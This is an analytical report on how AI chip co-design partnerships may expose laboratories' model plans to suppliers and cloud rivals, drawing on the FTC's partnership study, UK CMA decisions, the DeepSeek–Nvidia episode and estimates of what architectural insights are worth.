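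Broadcom's business with Anthropic is very large but less revealing. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner* reports that Anthropic has signed five-year equipment leases with Broadcom worth $161 billion and accounts for about half of the 32 gigawatts that Broadcom expects to sell through the start of 2028. Broadcom can get a good idea of how fast Anthropic plans to grow from these deals, but not of what a Claude model looks like, and Google sets the requirements for the TPU itself.

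The most useful knowledge that could pass between Broadcom's customers may be about circuit design rather than models. OpenAI used its own models to redesign Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits, and estimates that the changes reduced the area of standard logic cells by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Google could use a better multiplier in a TPU without knowing anything about OpenAI's plans. Broadcom would see such circuits if it received the RTL, but it might struggle to recognise the technique if OpenAI sent only a list of gates.

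Information about one customer's requirements could also reach others through Broadcom. An engineer who knew that OpenAI wanted four-bit arithmetic at nearly four times the eight-bit speed might suggest the same to Google, perhaps without remembering where the idea came from. Broadcom also reuses its own design blocks and switches for several customers, as suppliers are expected to. If it made a switch faster at OpenAI's request, other buyers would get the faster switch too and might wonder which customer had asked for it.

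Broadcom has strong reasons not to pass on its customers' secrets deliberately. It doesn't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic in language models, so it could profit from their secrets only by giving them to another customer. Broadcom expects about $58 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, and Tan has said this should roughly double in each of the next two years. That growth depends on competing AI companies being willing to share their designs with Broadcom, and they can choose other suppliers. Amazon, for example, turned down Marvell's proposal for Trainium3 and chose Alchip. A single proven leak could cost Broadcom far more than any customer would pay for the information.

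The weak point in this argument is that a leak may be hard to prove. If a future TPU handled four-bit numbers much as Jalapeño does, OpenAI would have trouble showing that Google hadn't thought of it independently, especially since Jalapeño's specifications are now public. A supplier's reputation suffers only from leaks that customers notice. Concern for reputation also does much more to deter a manager from handing over a document than to stop an engineer who moves between customers' projects from reusing what worked. Customers use contracts and staffing rules to address that risk. There doesn't seem to be a public case of one Broadcom customer obtaining another's AI chip secrets through Broadcom, but such leaks could have gone undetected.

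Chip companies take similar risks with OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI said one of its models had rewritten circuit code (RTL) for AMD's flagship GPU, improving a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. AMD has already included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture. The model had to work on AMD's RTL, and OpenAI designs its own accelerator. AMD apparently judged the improvement to be worth the risk, or trusted the controls on the model's access. Neither company has described those controls in detail.

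### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's designs

Microsoft, an early investor in OpenAI and its main cloud supplier, has had a contractual claim on much of OpenAI's technology. On 28 October 2025, two weeks after the Broadcom announcement, OpenAI and Microsoft (2025) published matching summaries of revised terms. Microsoft's rights to "research", one of two groups of OpenAI's intellectual property under those terms, would end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel verified that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). "Research" means the confidential methods used to develop models and systems.

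Microsoft also kept its rights to model architecture, weights, inference code and "any IP related to data center hardware and software". The companies did not count these as research, so the rights would not expire on that schedule. They excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from the agreement altogether. The summaries don't mention Jalapeño, but a chip that OpenAI built for its data centres clearly seems to fall under data-centre hardware.

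Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's hardware designs have been less clear since April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft keeps a licence, now non-exclusive, to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products through 2032". The only reference to data-centre hardware in the announcement is a statement that the companies are collaborating on next-generation silicon. The announcement may cover only what changed, in which case Microsoft's hardware rights continue. Alternatively, the new licence may be limited to models and products, and the hardware rights may have lapsed.

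OpenAI also said it was winding down the transfer of "frontier research IP", apart from what Microsoft needs to sell OpenAI's products, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Under the October definitions, chip designs aren't research, so this wouldn't affect them. It seems more likely than not that Microsoft still has some rights to Jalapeño's design, but only the full contract could confirm it. Even if Microsoft has those rights, it may not have the design files, and neither company has said whether OpenAI has handed over any RTL.

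These rights could matter more than Broadcom's access because Microsoft has rights on both the chip and model sides of the design. Broadcom may have to guess why OpenAI made the network faster within a rack than between racks, but someone with the model architecture and inference code could work out the reason. Microsoft could use the answer in designing its own accelerators. Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to install large numbers of the Maia 300, its third-generation accelerator, designed for work such as coding and complex business tasks. Microsoft may also run Jalapeño racks, since Tan named it as one of the partners whose data centres would house OpenAI's chips.

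### Anthropic's own chip

Anthropic has started a chip programme too, but has said little about it. Rumours appeared in April 2026. On 2 July, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*, described the project as early-stage and said Anthropic hadn't committed to a design. On 5 August, a spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that Anthropic would design a chip together with its future language models, as SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) relates. The reports differ in how solid they are:

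| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Anthropic plans to co-design a chip with its future models | Confirmed by a company spokesperson |
| Anthropic is building its own chip team | Reported by Business Insider and supported by a job advertisement |
| The chip is for inference | Reported; SiliconANGLE calls it likely |
| Samsung will manufacture it | Reported, not confirmed |
| Broadcom will implement it | Not confirmed; Broadcom's known role is supplying TPU systems |

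Two days after the announcement, Martindale (2026) still described Samsung only as the reported manufacturer in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*. If the report is right, Samsung would receive the finished layout, since a foundry can't make a chip without it. A layout contains billions of shapes and very little explanation. Samsung could work out the main quantities from it, such as the amount of on-chip memory and the number of links, but a foundry has even less need than Broadcom to know what they are for. Samsung also makes HBM, so it could learn how much HBM Anthropic wants with each chip.

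The job advertisement suggests that Anthropic wants to do more of the work itself than laboratories usually have. It plans to build simulations in which Claude learns to test new chip designs, especially through formal verification, which checks mathematically that a circuit does what its designers specified. Verification engineers need to understand the circuits in detail, so doing this work in-house would mean one fewer group of outsiders sees the design.

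### Whether designing in-house reduces disclosure

Designing a chip in-house keeps the forecast of future models, the most sensitive information in the project, inside the laboratory. The companies that implement and manufacture the chip see a design based on that forecast, usually long after the research decisions behind it. They are also less likely than a cloud company to build competing models. OpenAI's arrangement with Broadcom reveals less about future models than Anthropic's advice to Amazon does, even though Broadcom sees a complete chip and Amazon may only have heard descriptions of what Claude needs.

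In exchange, the laboratory has to protect a new secret, the chip itself, and show it to more companies. The implementation partner, the foundry, the rack builder and possibly the suppliers of design software all see some part of it. The laboratory also needs hardware engineers who know its model plans, and they can take that knowledge to another chip company.

A chip of its own would reduce what Anthropic discloses only if it replaced some of the chips that others design. That looks unlikely for many years, because Anthropic has committed to running its models on Trainium for a decade and to paying for TPUs into the 2030s. Amazon will still need to know what future Claude models require. OpenAI is in a similar position, since it says it will keep deploying accelerators from Nvidia and other suppliers widely for training and inference. Jalapeño doesn't train models, so OpenAI's work on training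 kernels will continue on hardware that other companies designed.

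## Do partners that build rival models use what they learn?

Cloud companies use what they learn from AI laboratories to build better chips, as the laboratories intend. There seems to be no public evidence that any of them has used knowledge from chip work to build a rival model, but outsiders probably wouldn't find out if one had. The best official evidence is a heavily redacted US government study whose coverage ends in September 2024. It shows that at least one cloud company planned to train its own models on text produced by its partner's models, not on anything it learned from designing chips.

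### How the FTC got the documents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer-protection law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions and hand over documents even when it isn't investigating a specific offence. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

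The FTC asked for the agreements, with any side letters, and for senior managers' analyses of the deals. It also requested documents showing how the partners dealt with each other, including the dates and subjects of their regular meetings. The only question that mentions chips is about competitive conditions, so most of the study's findings on chip design probably came from documents about the wider partnerships.

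The companies supplied information until September 2024. Staff removed names and figures to protect trade secrets, so many findings refer to "at least one" cloud company or to a "respondent", which could be any of the five.

### What the study found about chips

Staff found that the partners planned to develop the cloud companies' chips together, with the laboratories testing them and giving feedback. More than one cloud company described this as part of the collaboration, both publicly and in private documents. One was presumably Amazon, since it and Anthropic talk openly about Trainium. Another may have been Microsoft. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that Microsoft had shared the designs for its Maia accelerator, and that the two companies had refined it together and tested it with OpenAI's models. OpenAI was therefore advising Microsoft on Maia before it began designing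 Jalapeño.

One participant estimated that co-design had improved the price-performance of the cloud company's chips (the computing they deliver per dollar). FTC staff did not publish the size of the improvement or name the company that made the estimate. The estimate could be inflated, because a laboratory might exaggerate the value of its advice and a cloud company might want to justify its investment. If it is roughly right, it is the study's most direct evidence that a cloud company benefited from what a laboratory taught it about chips.

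When a laboratory helps a cloud company improve a chip, everyone who uses the chip benefits, including the cloud company's own model developers. They benefit by running their models on it, even if they learn none of the laboratory's secrets. A laboratory that helps a competitor design a chip accepts this from the start.

One cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". It expected that working closely with the laboratory would make its chips, networks, systems software and data centres more competitive. That list doesn't include models, so the company was apparently thinking about winning cloud customers. Infrastructure needs reveal little about a model's architecture, but a multi-year forecast of them would still show roughly where the laboratory's research was heading.

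Board notes from one cloud company recorded that its partnership gave it early access to hardware innovations. Staff redacted the passage they quoted, so readers can't tell what the innovations were or who made them.

Some motives for chip partnerships had little to do with learning about models. At least one cloud company saw its partnership as a way to keep a major laboratory from training only on a competitor's chips. For that purpose, Amazon or Google would gain as much if Anthropic were an ordinary customer that never discussed its plans.

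### What it found about models

The evidence that cloud companies wanted to learn how to build models comes from other parts of the partnerships. More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to some of the laboratory's core technology, which staff define as including models, training methods and source code. In some cases the cloud company could test or sell what it received. Early in one partnership, the cloud company listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the partners might share. These insights are part of the training recipe, most of which a chip designer does not need.

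Documents leave little doubt that at least one cloud company entered a partnership partly to get better at building models. In one document, a cloud company described strategic partnerships as "a bridge until our own model is competitive". In another, the stated reason for working with a laboratory was that the cloud company could "more quickly learn the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models". At least one cloud company had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it.

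In a meeting at one cloud company, executives agreed that it made no sense to spend money on generative AI twice, since the company had already invested in its partner. A cloud company that owns part of a laboratory has less to gain from beating it. Even so, all three cloud companies were developing their own models by the time the study came out, and one noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it.

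### Engineers on loan

The finding that matters most for chip partnerships concerns employee exchanges, not chips specifically. At least one partnership allowed the two companies to exchange employees, who could join the partner's teams, develop products with them and spend most of their time there. One respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about intellectual property and technology.

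Another document records interest in having senior engineers and data scientists work with the partner on faster inference, better fine-tuning, support for training and research into new architectures. Chip work and model work overlap most in faster inference. An engineer who makes a model run faster on a particular chip usually has to read the model's kernels, and so learns part of the architecture. After a year of this, an engineer who returns to the cloud company can be useful to its model developers without copying any files.

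Staff also cite an internal document in which a respondent described the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research, but they quote only that word. The respondent could have been a laboratory worried about its partner or a cloud company discussing how the arrangement might look. The document concerned research in general, and staff didn't connect it with chip design.

### How much weight the study can bear

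FTC staff listed "confidential chip co-design" among the information that cloud companies may be able to use to develop their own models and applications. They didn't explain how knowledge from chip work would help build a model, and they gave no example of a company using it that way. The other items on the list, such as the models themselves and the methods for developing them, would be more useful for that purpose.

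The lack of an example is only weak evidence that partners haven't used what they learned. The orders didn't ask directly whether model developers had used information from chip projects, and few companies would record such use in a paper for senior managers. Staff also said they had not assessed whether anyone broke the law, and that analysing the partnerships' effects on competition was beyond the scope of their work.

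The findings are hard to combine because the companies are anonymous. It is unclear from the published text whether one company swapped engineers with its partner, got a forecast of the partner's hardware needs and planned to train on the output of the partner's models, or whether three different companies did these things. A company that did all three would have had many ways to learn from a competitor, but each case would be much less worrying if the companies were different.

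The documents are also dated. Two months after they end, Anthropic and Amazon announced that AWS would be Anthropic's "primary training partner" and that the two companies would work closely on future generations of Trainium. Microsoft and OpenAI have revised their agreement at least twice since then. The study therefore describes an early stage of chip partnerships, when laboratories probably had less influence on chip designs than they do now.

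### The commissioners and the companies

The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to release the study, but two rejected part of it. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publication because he thought Congress and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. He dissented from Section 5, where staff discuss the partnerships' possible effects. He thought a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, couldn't support predictions, and advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

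In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) expressed concerns about Section 5 but thought the FTC study left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI products and markets. She suggested that the agency might later examine whether agreements between such companies restrict free speech. Lina Khan, then FTC chair, was more concerned about the flow of information. She said in the FTC press release that partnerships with big technology companies can "reveal sensitive information that can undermine fair competition".

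Most of the chip findings are in Section 4, which Ferguson didn't dispute. These include the co-development plans, the price-performance estimate, the exchange of engineers and the crystal ball. The board notes and the remark about cloning are in Section 5. They come from company documents, so his charge of speculation applies only to the conclusions staff drew from them.

Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and the FTC now lists Holyoak as a former commissioner. Weber and Levesque (2025), two antitrust lawyers, wrote that the study's significance was uncertain because the new administration's emphasis on AI innovation seemed to be changing the agency's priorities.

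The companies said little in public, and none of the replies reported here dealt with what the partners' engineers learn from one another. Bloomberg's *Microsoft-OpenAI Partnership Raises Antitrust Concerns, FTC Says* (2025) quotes Rima Alaily, Microsoft's deputy general counsel, who credited the partnership with enabling one of the most successful AI start-ups and a wave of investment. Google, Amazon and Anthropic declined to comment, and OpenAI didn't immediately respond. When the FTC's study began, a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company hoped it would expose firms less open than Google Cloud. Microsoft said that collaboration between American companies was keeping the country ahead in AI, according to Reuters' *US opens antitrust probe on investments by Microsoft in OpenAI*.

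### The British inquiries

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same kinds of partnership under merger law. Its question was narrower because it can act only if two businesses have come under common control and are large enough in the UK. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence", the ability to affect how the other company runs its business.

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* lists work on future Trainium and Inferentia chips as part of the partnership but doesn't examine what Amazon learned from it. The CMA decided in September 2024 that it had no jurisdiction, because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and it found no market in which the two companies together supplied 25% or more. It therefore never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

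Two months later, the CMA did reach a view on influence in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). It reviewed a large volume of internal documents and concluded that Google didn't have material influence over Anthropic. Google had non-voting shares and no board seat. It could consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights. The CMA also noted that Gemini and Claude were two of the leading AI models and that the companies' chatbots competed.

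Amazon welcomed the first decision as an acknowledgement that the CMA lacked jurisdiction, according to The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. After the second, Anthropic described itself as an independent company in a press statement published by the East Anglian Daily Times. Anthropic may well be independent, but a supplier can learn a great deal from a customer it has no power over, so neither decision is much evidence about the flow of knowledge.

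The CMA considered the transfer of know-how when Microsoft took on the core team of Inflection, an AI start-up, and gained access to its intellectual property. According to *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* (2024), a review by the law firm Linklaters, the CMA gave considerable weight to the team's know-how in deciding that Microsoft had acquired a business. It cleared the deal because Inflection had only a small presence in the UK. Engineers on loan return to their employer, so they wouldn't count as an acquisition in the same way, but they can also carry much of a laboratory's know-how to another company.

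### Where chip and model teams meet

In a blog post about the study, FTC staff listed questions they had left open, including how cloud companies share information among their AI developers, investment divisions and cloud teams. The answer matters for chip partnerships because a laboratory's advice to chip designers harms the laboratory only if the advice reaches the people building rival models.

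In December 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced a new organisation under Peter DeSantis, a senior AWS executive. It combines the artificial general intelligence team, which builds Amazon's Nova models, with the custom-chip business that includes Trainium, and with quantum computing. One reason Jassy gave was the advantage of optimising models, chips and cloud software together. DeSantis became responsible for both the chips that Anthropic helps to shape and models that compete with Claude, but the announcement doesn't show that the engineers work together.

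The change may matter less than it seems, because the two teams were already talking. Annapurna's Nafea Bshara had said earlier in 2025 that Amazon's model developers gave his team valuable feedback. Knowledge could also leak from the chip team to the model team in ordinary conversation. If a Nova researcher asked why the next Trainium would have an unusual new unit, an honest answer might reveal that a big customer wanted it. DeSantis has the authority over both teams to forbid such explanations, but he is also under pressure to improve Nova.

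Google's chip and model teams have worked closely together for longer. According to Jeff Dean, researchers at Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, are in constant contact with the TPU's architects. A TPU architect who learned something about Claude could therefore easily pass it on to the Gemini team.

At Google, knowledge is perhaps more likely to pass through the engineers who support the software. When a compiler fault affects Claude, Anthropic has to send Google some kind of test program, and Google's compiler engineers also support Gemini. An engineer who has fixed an unusual operation for a customer might see a chance to use it elsewhere. Whether this can happen depends on who handles customers' faults and who else can read the records, which Google's general statements about its TPUs don't cover.

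Nvidia, whose GPUs most laboratories use, also publishes its own language models, called Nemotron, with open weights and descriptions of their architectures. If a laboratory asked Nvidia's engineers for help with a kernel and a private idea from it ended up in a Nemotron model, every competitor could copy it. The laboratory could at least see that this had happened, which it couldn't easily do with a closed model such as Gemini. Nvidia also earns its money mainly from selling chips to these laboratories, so it has less reason than Google to want a better model than theirs.

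Microsoft also designs chips and builds models, but it has had less need to learn about OpenAI through chip work because its agreements have given it rights to OpenAI's models.

### What the companies say about separation

Amazon tells Bedrock customers that it doesn't use their prompts or the models' answers to train its own models. Google tells its cloud customers that it won't train models on their data without permission. These promises matter a great deal to a bank that sends its documents to Claude through either cloud.

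Cloud companies' general promises about customer data are less helpful to Anthropic as a chip adviser than as a cloud customer. An engineer who says in a design meeting that future models will need much less memory per conversation has not uploaded any data to a cloud service, so any protection for the remark must come from the confidentiality terms between the companies and from how the chip team handles it. The general promises may not cover special arrangements between partners either. According to Bloomberg, at least one of the agreements in the FTC study gave the cloud company access to the output of the laboratory's model.

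Nvidia, Amazon and Google don't seem to have published rules on whether an engineer who worked on a customer's kernels or chip requirements can then work on the company's own models, though they may well have internal ones. The FTC study gives one reason not to rely solely on a company's account of how it separates its teams. At least one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled its investment in a laboratory and the laboratory's commitment to buy cloud services, but FTC staff found documents suggesting that several respondents saw such investments and commitments as linked.

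Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep Anthropic's secrets. It owns part of Anthropic, which has committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Amazon would put some of that at risk if Anthropic caught it copying. As with Broadcom, this probably deters open copying more than subtler uses. A Nova researcher who heard a hint about a large customer's plans might start looking for a way to do the same. Amazon would then reach the result through its own experiments, and neither Anthropic nor a regulator could easily tell what had prompted them.

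## What is the knowledge worth to someone who obtains it?

Knowing a model's architecture doesn't let anyone run the model, so it is worth far less than the weights to someone who wants a working model. But a good architectural idea can be worth more than the weights to someone who is designing the next model and has the computing power to train it. A chip partner also hears about models that the laboratory hasn't trained yet, and this is probably the most valuable knowledge, because competitors tend to match a released model within months.

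### Architecture, recipe and weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, compares the theft of model weights with the theft of "insights", meaning techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, including architectural designs and training methods. Someone who steals the weights has a working model at once, while someone who steals an insight still has to build something with it but can use it in every later model. The example given is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training. Anyone who had learned the method before its inventors published it could have made every model they trained afterwards more useful.

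In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo roughly estimated that stealing a model's weights saves the thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that running the model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens at the time. But the thief might also need to know the exact architecture, which Nevo said cannot always be fully inferred from the weights. A chip partner's knowledge could therefore make stolen weights easier to use, even if it is worth little alone.

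| What the recipient has | What they can do with it | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Run the model and adapt it at once | Chips to run it on |
| Architecture only | Train a new model of the same shape | Data, a recipe, a great deal of compute |
| Training recipe only | Train their own models better | Data, compute, engineers who can apply it |
| Forecast of planned models | Design hardware for them, or start similar research early | The method that makes the plan work |

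Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is useless to a thief without chips, data and engineers, unless the thief sells it to someone who has them. The same applies to an architecture.

### Why it may be worth little

Many strong open-weight models have published architectures and aren't far behind closed models. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that since January the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months, slightly more than in October 2025, on an index that combines many benchmarks. A competent laboratory that knows none of the closed laboratories' secret architectures therefore seems to fall only months behind.

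Other measurements give a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

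The lag is a crude way to judge architecture, because it also reflects differences in compute, data and training recipes. Some open models may have caught up partly through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Distillation doesn't require knowledge of the other model's architecture, so the small gap is good evidence that a follower can keep up without that knowledge. It is weaker evidence about a laboratory that wants to take the lead, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from.

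Published architectures also make a secret one less valuable. DeepSeek has published how its models compress the KV cache, route tokens to experts and propose extra tokens, the three techniques that Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* highlights. A rival that obtained a closed laboratory's design would gain only its advantage over the best published one.

### How much compute a better architecture saves

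Several estimates find that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a study of language models from 2012 to 2023 that found this requirement halved about every eight months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a factor of about three a year, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both estimates with a guess of about four a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

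With a halving time of eight months, we can convert a saving into time:

months of progress = 8 × log₂(saving)

An idea that halves the compute for a training run is worth about eight months of ordinary progress. One that makes the run 1.25 times as efficient is worth about two and a half months.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate. It estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong objected that a few models drive the result, including Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, which is widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods.

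Epoch AI's data fit that objection. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scores slightly higher on Epoch's index than Grok 4, released six months earlier, though the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute to train, but labels that estimate speculative. Even if the true ratio is only 20, Kimi's developers knew or had access to something that would have been worth a great deal to xAI. The figures don't separate the effect of architecture from the effects of data, training recipe and distillation.

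In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace efficiency gains to particular ideas. They trained small models with and without each change and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes, including new activation functions and new ways of encoding a token's position, reduced compute by less than a factor of two. For mixture of experts, they used a factor of two from other researchers' work.

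The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the savings from each change predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. A rival that had already made its own improvements would therefore usually gain less from a leaked idea than the laboratory that developed it.

Only two changes account for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct up to 2023. Replacing LSTMs with transformers was worth a factor of 352 at 2023 computing budgets, and a better balance between model size and amount of training text was worth another 3.7. Their total is 3,360, which leaves a small factor for everything else:

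3,360 ÷ (352 × 3.7) ≈ 2.6

The transformer is an architecture, while the balance between model size and the amount of training text is part of the training recipe. If a laboratory's private architecture contains only ordinary refinements, learning one of them is probably worth a few months at most. If it contains something comparable to the transformer, learning it could be worth years. People outside the laboratory can't tell which kind of architecture it has.

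These figures are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million weights, and DeepSeek-V3 has more than 20,000 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues also measured only the compute used in training, while much of what a chip team learns concerns the cost of serving users. Their measure would barely reflect DeepSeek's much smaller KV cache.

Even a small efficiency improvement can save a lot of money. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, so an improvement that cut that by a tenth would have saved about $890 million. Anthropic would probably have spent the savings on more training, and a rival of similar size would get a similar benefit from the same idea if it didn't already have an equivalent.

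### What early notice adds

A finished design reflects the results of many experiments. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, not counting earlier research and test runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A chip partner that hears which design a laboratory chose learns the outcome of such experiments without paying for them.

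Some results can't be obtained from small experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* distinguishes advances that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute and may even hurt performance without it. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar pattern with transformers, which were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. A rival testing a rumoured idea on a small model could therefore wrongly conclude that it has little value. A chip partner that knows a leading laboratory is asking for hardware to support the idea has evidence that it works at full size.

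Timing matters at least as much, because chips take so long to develop that a partner may hear of a plan two years before the model exists. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they improve ninefold over that time. A forecast given to a chip team would cover only the part of this progress that affects hardware and would include little about how to achieve it. The laboratory might also change its plans, and the forecast would then mislead whoever had obtained it.

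### DeepSeek, Nvidia and Huawei

DeepSeek's dealings with chipmakers show knowledge moving in both directions. On 28 January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), which deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary about documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia. According to Moolenaar, the documents describe Nvidia staff helping DeepSeek train more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He also quoted an internal boast that DeepSeek-V3 needed only 2.788 million GPU hours for its full training.

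The letter is good evidence that Nvidia helped, but it gives little indication of how much, because it quotes only fragments and doesn't describe what the engineers did. The number of hours probably wasn't a secret, since DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million works out at about $2 for each of those hours. Moolenaar was arguing for strict enforcement of the rules on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, so he had a reason to make the help sound decisive. He also acknowledged that DeepSeek had looked like an ordinary commercial partner, entitled to Nvidia's standard support.

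In its records, Nvidia said it worked with DeepSeek to promote the AI ecosystem and improve its own products. It proposed selling DeepSeek's model as a ready-to-run package, and its materials describe using DeepSeek-R1 to write attention kernels automatically. That use needed no private information, because R1's weights are public. The letter gives no example of Nvidia changing a chip because of something DeepSeek told it.

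In a statement that Reuters reported and The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* reprinted, Nvidia replied that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. In the quoted statement, Nvidia neither confirmed nor disputed the account of the engineering help. The documents cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, when, by Moolenaar's own account, there was no public sign that the Chinese military was using DeepSeek's technology.

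Developers of major AI models normally show them to the leading chipmakers before release. In February 2026, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had stopped doing this with US chipmakers. Two unnamed people said that DeepSeek hadn't shown its coming V4 model to Nvidia or AMD, and had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks' head start to tune their software for it (The Standard, *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Huawei didn't respond.

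Since DeepSeek normally publishes its weights, Nvidia stood to lose only time. Ben Bajarin, an industry analyst quoted in the report, expected a minimal effect on Nvidia and AMD, partly because AI coding tools have cut the work of tuning software for a chip "from months to weeks". Huawei also gained only those few weeks, though they could help it show good performance on launch day. A closed laboratory's architecture doesn't become public at release, so a chipmaker with private access would keep its advantage for longer.

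Reuters couldn't establish why DeepSeek did this. Bajarin thought it was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to disadvantage US hardware and models in China. In the same report, a US official claimed that DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in apparent violation of export controls, and might try to remove the technical signs of their use. If that is true, DeepSeek had another reason to keep the model away from Nvidia's engineers, who would be better than most at recognising those signs. Neither Reuters nor its sources made that connection.

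### A rival laboratory

A rival laboratory can use an architecture most directly because it already has the chips, data and engineers that others who obtain it might lack. It could skip some experiments, or move people to a problem that someone else has evidently solved. It would still have to adapt the idea to its own training recipe.

A rival could also estimate its competitor's costs. It could use the active weights and KV cache per token to estimate roughly how fast the competitor's chips can generate text, and a large buyer of computing knows roughly what a chip costs per hour. The rival could then work out how far the competitor could cut its prices before losing money. For this purpose, the overall ratios that a laboratory gives its chip partner early on are nearly as useful as the full architecture.

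### A chipmaker

A chipmaker with no models of its own would use a clever attention design mainly as a guide to what to build. A forecast of what models will need from hardware could be worth a great deal to it, because a chip with the wrong balance of memory and arithmetic is hard to sell. A supplier that works with several laboratories can compare their forecasts and see where they agree, which none of the laboratories can do.

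The chipmaker can also use the knowledge in negotiations. Suppose a laboratory's next model runs well only on groups of more than 100 closely linked chips, which few suppliers sell. A supplier that knows this can charge more. A supplier that learns the laboratory has already tuned its kernels for a competitor's chip knows it has to offer a discount. A laboratory can therefore lose some bargaining power by explaining what it needs, even to a partner that will never build a model.

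Google and Amazon are both chipmakers and rival laboratories, so they could in principle gain in both ways.

### A foreign state

A state that wants a powerful model quickly would rather have the weights than the architecture. The architecture is more attractive to a state whose laboratories are short of good chips, because efficient methods can partly make up for weak hardware. As an example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek, whose models came close to leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the compute. A design that tolerates slow links between chips, as DeepSeek's did, would be particularly useful under export controls.

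The largest efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues found grow with the amount of compute, which suggests that knowing an architecture is worth less to those with less compute. A state with few chips could learn the best architecture and still gain less from it than the laboratory that invented it. It could use a forecast more directly, to guide its own accelerator designers.

Such information can also leak without a chip partner. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* reports that in 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed. Each company that holds part of a laboratory's plans is another target for foreign intelligence services, and a chip supplier may guard a customer's plans less carefully than it guards its own.

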